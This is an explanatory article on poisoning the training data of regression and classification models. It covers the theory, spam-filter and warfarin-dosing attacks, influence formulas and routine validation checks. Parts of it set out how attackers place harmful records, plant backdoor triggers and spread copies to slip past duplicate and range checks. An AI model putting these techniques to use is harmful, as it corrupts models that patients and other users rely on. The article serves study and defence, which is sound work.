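# Training-data poisoning of statistical models: how it biases them, how validation detects it, and how risk registers treat it

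## What is training-data poisoning, and how does it differ from ordinary bad data?

Training-data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the records of past cases used to fit a predictive model, in order to change its predictions. It is one branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data. An attacker can do this without touching the finished model, by adding records to the training data, which organisations often collect from people and devices outside their control.

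Ordinary data sets are also full of mistakes, many of which statistical methods can handle. Poisoned records differ because someone chose them for their effect on the model.

### Fitting a predictive model

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how much warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, a new patient will need. Its records of past patients list inputs, such as age, weight and other medicines, and an outcome, the weekly dose that suited each patient. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked a dosing model of this kind in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, which they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression. They found that poisoning could change most patients' predicted doses by a large margin.

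Linear regression predicts the dose as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

predicted dose = w₁ × age + w₂ × weight + … + b

Fitting the model means finding the values of the w's and b that minimise a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on the records. The usual loss is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared residuals over all n records. A record's residual is its observed dose minus its predicted dose. Ordinary least squares minimises this loss. Ridge regression and the lasso, two common variants, add a penalty for large weights, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in one sample. Because the residuals are squared, an error of 20 milligrams adds a hundred times as much to the loss as an error of 2, regardless of who supplied the record.

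A flexible enough model can reproduce every record it was fitted to and still fail on the next patient, so a low loss on those records proves little. Analysts therefore divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the model, for instance how heavy a penalty to apply. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use the error on it to estimate how well the model will do on new patients.

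### Records chosen for their effect

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a paper on a widely used type of classifier, defines poisoning as the injection of "specially crafted attack points" into the training data. Jagielski and colleagues make the crafting precise with two nested problems:

choose D_p to maximise W(D′, θ\*), where θ\* minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)

The second half describes the analyst's usual task, which is to fit the model to the clean training records D_tr and the poisoned records D_p together by finding the weights and constant, θ\*, that minimize the loss L. The first half describes the attacker's task, which is to find the poisoned records that do the most harm after fitting, where W measures the harm on some clean data D′. Unlike ordinary errors, poisoned records are chosen to increase this harm, though real attackers may settle for an approximate solution.

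Random noise is the kind of ordinary bad data that is easiest to contrast with poisoning. Staff misread scales and mistype doses, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and in a large data set the errors mostly cancel. A dose model that ignores every input and predicts the average dose for everyone shows the difference. Suppose there are 990 clean records whose random errors have a standard deviation, or typical size, of 15 milligrams. Those errors move the average by about 15/√990, roughly half a milligram. If an attacker adds 10 records, each 60 milligrams above the true average, they move it by 10 × 60/1,000, or 0.6 milligrams, so the two effects are similar in size. With 99,000 clean records and 1,000 poisoned ones, the random errors move the average by only about 0.05 milligrams, but the attacker's records still move it by 0.6 because they make up the same share of the data.

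Bad records that all push a classifier the same way can also have a large effect. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three standard models on small images of handwritten digits and of clothing. When they replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, accuracy fell by at most about 7 percentage points. In a separate test, they stamped a small white square on the corner of 5% of the training images and gave all of those images the same label. The models then assigned that label to 97–100% of the marked test images from other classes, while accuracy on unmarked images fell by less than one percentage point. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first measures general accuracy and the second measures the attacker's success. But the second test used only a quarter as many bad records and still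 gave the attacker nearly complete control over how the models labeled marked images.

Systematic errors in ordinary data also fail to average out, so that failure alone does not identify poisoning. If one clinic records daily doses while the others record weekly ones, all its errors go in the same direction, and adding more of its records does not help. But the cause of the mistake is unrelated to the model, and the errors are confined to that clinic, so an auditor who finds the cause can correct every affected record at once. A poisoner can choose the direction that does the most damage, spread the records over several clinics and keep each value plausible.

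Drift is a change in the world that leaves old records out of date. If doctors adopt a new drug that alters how much warfarin patients need, last year's records become misleading even though they were accurate when clerks entered them. The usual remedy is to refit the model on fresh data, which can give an attacker a chance to poison it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes detectors that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors because the plant's signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can cause the detector to miss a real attack later.

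The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks on a model's inputs after training as evasion. These attacks don't change the model. Typing a false weight into the finished dosing program gives one patient a wrong dose, whereas poisoning the training records changes the program's answers even for patients whose details are all correct, until somebody refits the model without the bad records.

### Goals, knowledge and capability

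Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. An availability attack aims to make the model useless by worsening its predictions overall. A targeted attack, also called an integrity attack, changes predictions only on chosen inputs. For example, it might change the predicted doses for patients over eighty while keeping everyone else's close to correct. In the nested problem above, the attacker switches between these goals by changing whether W measures harm on clean data in general or only on the chosen patients.

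A backdoor is a targeted attack in which a particular feature of the input, the trigger, causes the wrong behaviour. The white square was a trigger. In a dosing model, the trigger might be an odd combination of values in two rarely used fields. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker has to add the trigger to those inputs.

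A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the fitting method and perhaps even the fitted weights. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond what ordinary use reveals, and grey-box covers everything in between. Papers define these terms differently. The "black-box" attacker of Jagielski and colleagues cannot see the hospital's records or the fitted weights, but knows which inputs the model uses and how the analyst fits it, and can collect a substitute data set to test the attack on. Under NIST's definitions, that attacker is grey-box. Whatever the label, keeping the training data secret does not stop an attacker who can gather similar data elsewhere.

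An attacker's capability is what they can alter. Some attackers can add whole records. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who can set both the inputs and the dose to any value within a fixed range, typically the range of the clean data. Other attackers can change only the outcomes of existing records, which in classification means flipping labels. They have finer control in regression, because a dose is a number and they can choose how wrong to make it.

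Some attackers can change inputs but not outcomes. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning and give malware detection as an example. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus tools determine whether it is labeled malicious. The hospital's equivalent would be a tampered home scale that sends false weights while the pharmacy system records the true dose.

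### The poisoning rate

The poisoning rate is the share of the final training set that the attacker controls. If the attacker adds p records to n clean ones, the training set has n + p records and the rate is

p/(n + p)

The poisoning rate is the share of all training records that are poisoned, so ten poisoned records added to 990 clean ones give a rate of 1%. The ratio of poisoned records to clean ones, p/n, is slightly higher, and the gap widens as the attacker adds more records. Adding 250 poisoned records to 1,000 clean ones gives a ratio of 25% but a poisoning rate of 20%. If the attacker alters existing records instead, the total doesn't change, and the rate is the number altered divided by that total.

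Researchers have rarely studied poisoning rates above 20%. Jagielski and colleagues explain that an attacker can usually control only a small fraction of the participants in a crowdsourcing project or of the packets on a network. They also note that at higher rates, fitting an accurate model becomes mathematically ill-posed, if not impossible.

### Early history

Statisticians were working on a milder version of the problem in the 1960s. In Huber's contamination model, a share 1 − ε of the observations comes from the distribution the statistician has in mind, typically the normal bell curve Φ, and the remaining share ε comes from an unknown distribution H:

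F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH

Huber's contamination model was developed to deal with gross measurement errors. Even a few such errors can ruin a sample mean, which led to estimators that fall between the mean and the median. H, the distribution of the contaminating data, can be almost anything, so the model already covers some hostile data. However, it doesn't cover an opponent who inspects the clean sample before deciding what to add.

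Learning theory introduced an adversary who supplies some of the training data. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, Kearns and Li built on work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. They considered an algorithm that has to learn a yes-or-no rule from examples. Each example has probability β of coming from an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the algorithm's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that the algorithm can keep its error below ε for every distribution of examples only if β is less than ε/(1 + ε). For 90% accuracy, malicious examples must make up less than about 9% of the total.

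The proof uses two rules that disagree about two rare cases, u and w. The first rule makes u positive and w negative, and the second reverses this. If the first rule is true, genuine positive examples include u with probability ε, and the adversary keeps presenting w as positive. If the second is true, the adversary does the same with u. When β = (1 − β)ε, or equivalently β = ε/(1 + ε), the positive examples follow the same distribution whichever rule is true, and so do the negative ones. No amount of data can then show which rule is right. Learning can tolerate far more random mislabelling. Kearns and Li cite results by Angluin and Laird in which algorithms learn some classes of rule with nearly half the labels wrong. The theorem proves that more data cannot always average out an adversary's errors, but it is a worst-case result for yes-or-no rules, and a particular data set may tolerate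 more.

Theorists have not settled how much freedom to give the adversary. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples ("malicious" noise) with one who also chooses which examples to corrupt ("nasty" noise). A poisoner who can only submit new records is closer to the malicious case, while one with write access to the database is closer to the nasty case.

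The first practical targets included spam filters, which learn from past mail which words suggest spam. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, added about a hundred of the thousand most common English words to every spam message in a public collection. A filter trained on those messages learned to treat everyday words as evidence of spam. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 85% to 67%, because the filter was now flagging more legitimate mail. This was a laboratory test, and the researchers thought a real campaign would need the cooperation of all the most active spammers. The test came two years before the 2006 attack on worm detection that Vassilev and colleagues list as the first known case of poisoning.

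*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the evidence to that date. "Poisoning" then also covered padding a spam message with innocent words to get it past a filter, which would now count as evasion. Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack that flooded a filter with spam messages, each containing a single made-up word, to dilute the weight of every real spam word. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

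That judgement did not hold for long. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, put an entire dictionary into each attack message to make the filter reject good mail. Adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000, a poisoning rate of 1%, made the popular filter SpamBayes misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep the filter. The number of messages somewhat understates the size of the attack, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. At a rate of 2%, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker supplied more than four fifths of the text.

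They also tested a focused attack, in which a dishonest contractor sends spam full of a competitor's company and product names so that the victim's filter will discard the competitor's bid. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, set out an early taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in 2006. The 2008 paper classes the focused attack as a targeted availability attack because it stops good mail from arriving. But NIST now uses "availability poisoning" for attacks that degrade a model on almost everything, and would class this attack as targeted poisoning, a violation of integrity.

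## How can a few corrupted records bias a fitted model?

The mean is one of the simplest models anyone can fit, and a single record can move it any distance. If n records have the mean m and an attacker adds another with the value v, the new mean is

m + (v − m)/(n + 1)

Suppose 99 patients take an average of 30 milligrams of warfarin a week. Adding a hundredth record of 130 milligrams raises the average by 1 milligram, and adding one of 10,030 milligrams instead raises it by 100. An attacker who chooses the value of the added record can shift the average by any amount, unless someone limits the values a record may take. The median is much harder to move, because one extra record can shift it no further than the next value in order, however extreme the record is.

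Least squares has the same weakness as the mean, because a fitted slope is also a weighted sum of the outcomes. With a single input x,

slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / S, where S = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

and x̄ is the average input. Adding an amount d to one record's outcome changes the slope by (xᵢ − x̄)d/S. If the record sits at the average input, its outcome has no effect on the slope at all. If it sits far from the average, its outcome has a large effect.

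### Residual and leverage

The influence of a record is how much the fitted model changes when the analyst removes it. For least squares there is an exact formula, which *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) traces to statistical work from around 1980:

β̂ − β̂₋ᵢ = (X′X)⁻¹ xᵢ eᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

Here β̂ is the list of fitted coefficients (the constant and the weights), and β̂₋ᵢ is the same list after a refit without record i. X is the table of inputs, with a row for each record and a column of ones for the constant. Record i has the row xᵢ, the residual eᵢ and the leverage hᵢᵢ, which equals xᵢ′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the inputs. With one input, the matrices reduce to ordinary arithmetic:

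hᵢᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/S

change in slope = (xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ / (S(1 − hᵢᵢ))

A harmful record needs both a residual and leverage because the formula multiplies them. A record far out among the inputs but exactly on the line has a residual of zero, so removing it does not change the line. A record with an extreme outcome at the average input can raise or lower the whole line slightly but cannot tilt it. *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) measures a record's influence as the sum of the squared changes in all predictions when record i is removed. This sum equals eᵢ²hᵢᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ)², which depends only on the record's residual eᵢ and leverage hᵢᵢ. Cook's distance, a standard diagnostic, is a rescaled version of this sum.

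A record with high leverage pulls the line towards itself, which makes its own residual smaller. The term 1 − hᵢᵢ in the denominator corrects for this. Dividing the residual by it gives the error in predicting that record from a line fitted without it. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) prefers this leave-one-out error as a measure of predictive performance because the ordinary residual understates the prediction error.

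A record with tiny leverage can still shift a model's estimates if its residual is very large. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, re-examined a randomised trial of small loans in Mexico that covered about 16,500 households. The regression predicted business profit from whether a household was in the group with access to the loans. The estimated effect of access was a loss of $4.55 a fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of 2.55. All households in the same group had the same leverage, so the 15 were influential because their profits were extreme. The first reversal is less surprising than it sounds, because the original estimate was within one standard error of zero. The second is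 harder to dismiss, and it depended on ordinary survey records that nobody had planted to change the result.

### Five bad records among a hundred

Suppose 100 clean records have inputs x spaced evenly from 0.005 to 0.995. Their outcomes follow y = 0.2 + 0.5x, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker adds five records, all with x = 1 and y = 0, while the clean line predicts y = 0.7 at x = 1. The poisoning rate is 5/105, or 4.8%.

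The noise averages out over repeated samples, so the calculation can leave it aside. The clean inputs average 0.5 and the clean outcomes average 0.45. S is 8.33, and the matching sum of products, Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ), is 4.17, which gives the clean slope of 4.17/8.33 = 0.50. The five added records change each of these quantities:

- The average input rises to 55/105, or 0.524.
- The average outcome falls to 45/105, or 0.429.
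- S rises to 9.52.
- The sum of products falls to 3.09.

The new slope is 3.09/9.52, or 0.325, and the new constant is 0.429 − 0.325 × 0.524, or 0.258. The prediction at x = 1 is therefore 0.258 + 0.325 = 0.58 instead of 0.70. At x = 0, the model predicts 0.26 instead of 0.20, although the attacker put no records near there. The original and new lines cross at about x = 0.33.

Adding the bad records one at a time gives the following average fits:

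| Bad records | Poisoning rate | Slope | Prediction at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.460 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.422 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 0.387 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 0.355 | 0.603 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.325 | 0.583 |

The standard error of the clean slope is 0.1/√8.33, or about 0.035. Sampling error alone would rarely move the slope by more than 0.07, but the five corrupted records move it by 0.175.

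The influence formula gives the same answers in reverse. In the poisoned fit, each bad record has a residual of −0.583 and a leverage of 0.033, against an average leverage of 0.019. Removing one of them changes the slope by only 0.030, because the other four still hold the line down. *Testing Most Influential Sets* extends the formula to a whole set of records. If the set is called B, and λ is the ridge penalty (zero for ordinary least squares), then

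β̂ − β̂₋B = (X₋B′X₋B + λI)⁻¹ X_B′e_B

where X_B and e_B hold the inputs and residuals of the set, X₋B holds the remaining inputs and I is the identity matrix. For the slope in the example, this comes to 5 × 0.5 × (−0.583)/8.33, or −0.175, which is the whole of the damage. Five times the single-record figure would be only 0.151. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) uses the term joint influence for records that matter more together than their separate scores suggest, and notes that some records look unimportant until others have gone, which is a form of masking.

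The effect of the five records on the fit depends on both their residual and their leverage. If they were moved to x = 1 and y = 0.7, they would lie on the clean line and leave the fit unchanged. If they were moved to x = 0.5 and y = 0, they would have a residual of −0.45 from the clean line, but the slope would stay at 0.50 and every prediction would fall by 0.02.

### Where the harmful records lie

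An attacker who wants the worst possible model has to solve the two nested problems described earlier, which mathematicians call bilevel optimisation. This is difficult because the line moves when the analyst refits the model with the attacker's records included. The attacker therefore can't score a candidate record by its distance from the current line, and has to compare the errors of the refitted lines that different sets of records would produce.

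With one input and k identical bad records, the problem has a solution that fits on one line. Let r be the distance of the bad records from the clean line, and let h₀ be 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S, worked out from the n clean records alone. The added mean squared error on those records is then

k²r²h₀ / (n(1 + kh₀)²)

Because of the r² term, the harm grows with the square of the distance from the line, so the most harmful outcome value is always at one end of the permitted range. The harm also grows with h₀ as long as kh₀ is below 1, so inputs at the ends of their range tend to do more harm. In the five-record example, x and y must lie between 0 and 1, so the candidates are the four corners of a square. Noise alone gives a mean squared error of 0.010, and the five records at x = 1 and y = 0 raise it to 0.0134. The corner at x = 0 and y = 1 is 0.8 from the clean line instead of 0.7, and five records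 there would raise the error to 0.0144. The other two corners are much closer to the line, and records there would raise the error to only 0.0103 and 0.0106.

Jagielski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for models with many inputs by working out which small change to a bad record would do the most additional harm. That change moves the outcome further from the original line, and moves the inputs both away from the line and in the direction the poison has already shifted the model. They observed that the most effective records end up near the corners of the permitted range.

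Being near a corner does not make a record look odd, however. Analysts usually turn a field such as "other medicines" into a set of yes-or-no columns, each holding 0 or 1. This step expanded the warfarin data from 67 fields to 167 columns. Every genuine patient is at one extreme or the other in each yes-or-no column, so bad records at the corners resemble genuine ones in those columns. Jagielski and colleagues found that their poisoned records were similar enough to the clean ones to defeat several standard methods for handling outliers, so they designed their own defence, TRIM.

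*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot invent records and may only alter the outcomes of genuine ones, within a limit on the total change. The attacker's influence then depends on the leverage of the existing records. In the example with 100 clean records, adding 1 to the outcome of a record at either end changes the slope by about 0.06, while doing so in the middle barely changes it. An attacker trying to shift the slope would therefore make most of the allowed change to records near the ends. In experiments with 100 training records, the altered outcomes also worsened predictions on test data that the attack had not used.

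Comparisons between attacks also depend on what each attacker maximises. In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) attacked the same four kinds of regression model as Jagielski and colleagues and reported larger errors at the same poisoning rates. But their attack maximises the loss on clean and poisoned records together, and a poisoned record adds to that total even if the line barely moves. Five records at x = 0.5 and y = 0, for example, would add a lot to the total without changing the slope. A high combined loss is therefore weaker evidence of harm than a high error on clean cases alone.

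### Damage to regression models

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on three public data sets: warfarin doses for 5,700 patients, interest rates on 887,383 loans from an online lender, and sale prices for 1,460 houses. They cut each set to 1,400 records so that the sizes matched, and varied the poisoning rate from 4% to 20%. They attacked ordinary least squares, ridge regression, the lasso and the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. At worst, poisoning raised the mean squared error to 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model.

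Some of that multiple reflects how accurate the clean model was, so such multiples are a poor guide to absolute damage. In the five-record example, the poison adds 0.0034 to the mean squared error whatever the noise. With a noise level of 0.1, this raises the error by about a third. If the clean records lay ten times closer to the line, the same five records would multiply the error by 35, although they would shift the predictions by the same amount.

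Jagielski and colleagues scaled house prices so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. The strongest attack on the lasso produced a mean squared error of 0.369, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6, or three fifths of the price range. The error reached this level at a poisoning rate of 12% and did not rise with more poison. On the loan data, the strongest attack on the lasso produced an error of 0.030 at a rate of 12% and 0.038 at 20%, a typical error of about a fifth of the range. They suggest that the attack did less damage there because a straight line never fitted the loan data well. The clean error was already high, and genuine records were scattered widely, so the attacker had less room to place records further out.

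For the warfarin model, they converted the errors into doses. Before poisoning, the median predicted dose was 30 milligrams a week. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the predicted doses changed as follows:

| Share of patients | Change under ridge regression | Change under the lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | at least 32% | at least 37% |
| 75% | at least 88% | at least 93% |
| 50% | at least 151% | at least 139% |
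| 25% | at least 274% | at least 224% |
| 10% | at least 460% | at least 359% |

Jagielski and colleagues call some of these figures averages in their text, but their table lists quantiles. The 139% is the median change in patients' doses under the lasso, and the average could be quite different. For someone on the median dose, a rise of 139% would bring the total to about 72 milligrams a week. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the median change was still about 75%.

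These results come from a white-box attacker who knew the training data and could set every field of every added record. Knowing the data had a limited effect. When the researchers designed the poison on a substitute data set and used it against the real one, the resulting error was within about 30% of the white-box result in ten of twelve comparisons. The largest drop was for ridge regression on house prices, where the error fell by half. Being able to set every field is a stronger assumption than knowing the data, and the experiments did not test attackers without that ability.

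### Damage to classifiers

A classifier predicts a category, which limits what the attacker can do with the outcome. Logistic regression, the closest relative of the linear model, gives each record a probability of belonging to the positive class:

m(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−β′x))

Logistic regression is fitted by choosing coefficients so that each record's inputs, multiplied by m(x) − y, sum to zero across the records. Here m(x) is the predicted probability and y is the label, 0 or 1, so m(x) − y can't exceed 1 in size. In least squares, an attacker can make the residual as large as the permitted range of outcomes allows. An attacker therefore has to rely more on the inputs to bias a logistic regression.

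Even so, the damage can be severe. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, attacked ridge-penalised logistic regression on eight data sets. They fixed the labels of the added records in advance, half in each class, and let the attack choose only the inputs, within the range of the clean training data. They added bad records equal to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the number of clean ones, which means poisoning rates of 4.8% to 16.7%. The following losses are averages over five random splits of the data:

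| Data set | Training records (approx.) | Inputs | Accuracy lost at a 4.8% rate (points) | Accuracy lost at a 16.7% rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | 1,380 | 57 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| US colleges | 233 | 17 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Forged banknotes | 412 | 4 | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Orange juice brands | 321 | 10 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Radar signals | 105 | 33 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Forensic glass | 64 | 9 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
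| Breast cancer biopsies | 205 | 9 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Stock market direction | 375 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Poisoning hardly reduced the stock market model's accuracy, but this is not a sign of resistance, because its accuracy before poisoning was only 51.2%, slightly better than a coin toss. The biopsy model is a better example of poisoning that has little effect. At the lowest poisoning rate, its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points, which many users would not notice.

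Accuracy can also hide damage, because it changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50%. On the spam data, accuracy stopped falling after the lowest poisoning rate, while the loss the attack was maximising rose from about 908 to 998. Costa and colleagues also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when a model's predictions bear no relation to the truth. It was close to zero once the added records reached 10% of the clean number for the spam model and 15% for the college model. Those models had become useless, though they could still be right more than half the time by always guessing the more common class.

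Worse results than these might be possible, because the attack stopped at solutions that no small adjustment could improve. Costa and colleagues gave a solver an hour on each problem to find the maximum loss, but it could not prove that it had found it in any of 128 runs. Its tightest upper limits were between 4% and 72% higher than the loss from the best attack. On the other hand, their attacker could choose values that no real record would contain, such as a fraction on a biopsy scale that has only whole numbers.

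Cruder poisoning does less harm, and the amount depends on the type of model. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments with images of digits and clothing, random wrong labels lowered the accuracy of the two linear classifiers by 2 to 7 percentage points. The third model, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees, each fitted to a different sample of the data. It lost no more than 0.75 points, even with 20% of its labels wrong. More wrong labels did not always do more harm. One linear classifier lost 6.6 points on the clothing images with 10% of labels wrong and 6.0 points with 20%, as one might expect when the wrong labels are chosen at random. The forest resisted random label errors but learned the white-square backdoor as thoroughly as the other models did.

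Optimised attacks also fail on some data sets. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the best attacks then known against linear classifiers, adding bad records equal to 3% of the clean ones. The error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points when the classifier had to tell a handwritten 6 from a 9, or a 1 from a 7. It rose by about 9 points for photographs of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 for a collection of emails. Different attacks did about equally well on the same data, so the variation came mostly from the data.

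Suya and colleagues then proved, for idealised bell-shaped classes, that a linear classifier can withstand even the best possible attack if the two classes are far apart, each class is tightly clustered, and the set of permitted records is small. To cause errors, an attacker must move the boundary between the classes into one of the clusters, and it has to move further when the gap is wide and the clusters are narrow. A low error on clean data does not guarantee such a gap. When the researchers removed the 3% of emails closest to the boundary, the clean task became easier, but poisoning still added more than 30 percentage points of error.

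### What raises or lowers vulnerability

As with the average dose earlier, a larger sample does not protect the slope against a fixed share of bad records. With 1,000 clean records instead of 100, five records at x = 1 and y = 0 would lower the slope only to 0.479, but fifty would lower it to 0.325, as before. The larger sample would also shrink the standard error to about 0.011, so the same shift of 0.175 would be 16 standard errors instead of five, and the analyst would be more confident in an equally wrong estimate.

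Broderick and colleagues derive a general version of this contrast. They define the noise of an analysis, which for a simple regression is roughly the spread of the residuals divided by the spread of the inputs. The standard error is this noise divided by √N, where N is the number of records, so it shrinks toward zero as the data grow. The largest change from removing a share α of the records is approximately the noise times a factor of at most √(α(1 − α)), a limit that does not depend on N. With 10,000 records, removing the most influential 1% could change the estimate by up to about ten standard errors. Their result is about removing existing records. An attacker who adds records has more freedom because they can choose the values.

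Noise makes a model's conclusions easier to overturn, but it also makes a given shift in its predictions look smaller relative to the model's error. Broderick and colleagues find that noisy data are more fragile, since a few records can reverse the sign of a weak effect. Such data contain records with large residuals, and the slope may be small to begin with, so a conclusion such as "the slope is positive" is easier to overturn. Jagielski and colleagues find that attacks achieved less on the loan data, which a straight line fitted poorly. The poor fit raises the clean error, so the same shift in predictions is a smaller multiple of it. The first effect is the main concern for an organisation that uses a model to decide whether something matters. For one that predicts doses, the more relevant measure is the shift itself, in milligrams.

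More inputs generally mean more leverage. In ordinary least squares, the leverages of all the records add up to the number of coefficients, so the average leverage is the number of coefficients divided by the number of records. With 1,400 records, the average is about 0.001 for a model with 2 coefficients and would be 0.12 for the warfarin model's 168. Leverage is most extreme in rare categories. If only one record has a particular entry in a yes-or-no column, its leverage is exactly 1, and the fitted model reproduces its outcome exactly, whatever that outcome is. The influence formula can't be used here because it divides by 1 − hᵢᵢ, which is zero. The next genuine patient in that category gets a prediction that depends entirely on one earlier record.

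The number of inputs alone is still a poor predictor of damage. In the experiments by Costa and colleagues, the banknote model had 4 inputs and lost 13 points at the lowest rate, while the radar model, with 33 inputs and about a quarter as many training records, lost fewer than 3. The penalty may explain part of the difference. Costa and colleagues used the same penalty throughout but summed the loss over records instead of averaging it, so the penalty had a stronger effect on the smaller training sets. They offer other possible reasons, such as how confidently the clean model classified its records, and say that their experiments do not establish a general rule.

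A penalty on large weights limits the damage by reducing the influence of every record, including the genuine ones. In the five-record example, suppose the line is fitted with a ridge penalty of 5 on the squared slope, added to the sum of squared residuals. The poison then lowers the slope by 0.099 instead of 0.175. But the penalty alone lowers the clean slope from 0.50 to 0.31, a larger drop than the five records caused without a penalty. Costa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on logistic regression that shows the same trade-off. The best penalty grew with the number of poisoned records and pushed the weights towards zero. Jagielski and colleagues chose the penalties for their ridge and lasso models by cross-validation, a routine method that compares penalties on held-back parts of the data, but poisoning still caused the damage described above.

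Bounds on permitted values limit how much each record can change the fit. Without a lower limit on y, the attacker in the example would need only one record, at x = 1 and y = −2.33, to have the same effect as five at y = 0. Limits on the inputs matter even more and are easier to forget. Suppose a misplaced decimal point produces a single record with an unremarkable outcome, y = 0, but an input of x = 10. Its leverage is 0.92, and it lowers the slope from 0.50 to just below zero. Its residual is only −0.44, smaller in magnitude than those of the five records at x = 1, because the line has moved almost all the way to meet it. A rule that x must lie between 0 and 1 would block this record but not the five at x = 1 and y = 0, because each of their values is within its permitted range and only the combination is wrong.

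## What do routine validation checks catch, and what do they miss?

A data team usually starts with the easiest checks. It applies format and range rules, looks for duplicates, and compares the sources with each other and each new batch with older data. After fitting the model, it tests the predictions on held-back records. The five bad records from the earlier example, all at x = 1 and y = 0, would pass several of these checks, including the test on held-back records.

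### Format, range and duplicate checks

A schema lists the fields a record must have, the type of each field and the values it may take. Software that enforces a schema rejects a record with text in the weight field or an age of 430. This catches many typing errors and careless attacks, but not the five bad records, whose values are all within range.

Teams can also write rules for combinations of fields. A rule that rejects any outcome below 0.3 when x is above 0.9 would remove all five bad records and almost no genuine ones, because a genuine outcome that low would lie at least 3.5 standard deviations below the clean line. But whoever writes the rule must already know how the fields are related. There are also many combinations to consider, since the 167 columns in the warfarin data form 13,861 pairs.

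Counting the records takes almost no effort. A hospital that expects 100 records and receives 105 should ask about the extra five, but a count reveals nothing if the attacker overwrote existing records. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, rank attacks by how much information about the clean data a simple detector would need to detect them. Detecting a change in the number of records requires only the correct total. Detecting a change in the distribution of one field requires that field's clean distribution, and detecting a change only in how two fields vary together requires their joint distribution.

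Duplicate checks look for records that match exactly or nearly, which matters for poisoning because copying a bad record multiplies its effect. The five poisoned records are identical, so an exact check would find them. An attacker could avoid this by spreading them over inputs from 0.96 to 1.00 and outcomes from 0.00 to 0.04. No two would then match exactly, and the slope would still fall from 0.50 to 0.34, compared with 0.325 for the identical copies. A looser check might catch the altered copies, but it would also flag genuine patients with similar records.

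Developers of large image models remove duplicates, often by giving each image a short code, or hash, that is the same or similar for matching images. Gupta and Passerone (2026) report in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* that removing duplicates cut a pool of 1.2 billion web images by about 10–20% in the pipeline for the image model DINOv2. The purpose was to make the collection more varied. They warn that such pipelines remain open to poisoning because they rely on huge amounts of unvetted outside data.

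### Comparing sources

If several organisations supply data, the analyst can leave out one source at a time, fit the model to the rest and measure its error on the source left out. *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2019) describes this method. A model fitted to clean sources should have a high error on a contaminated one.

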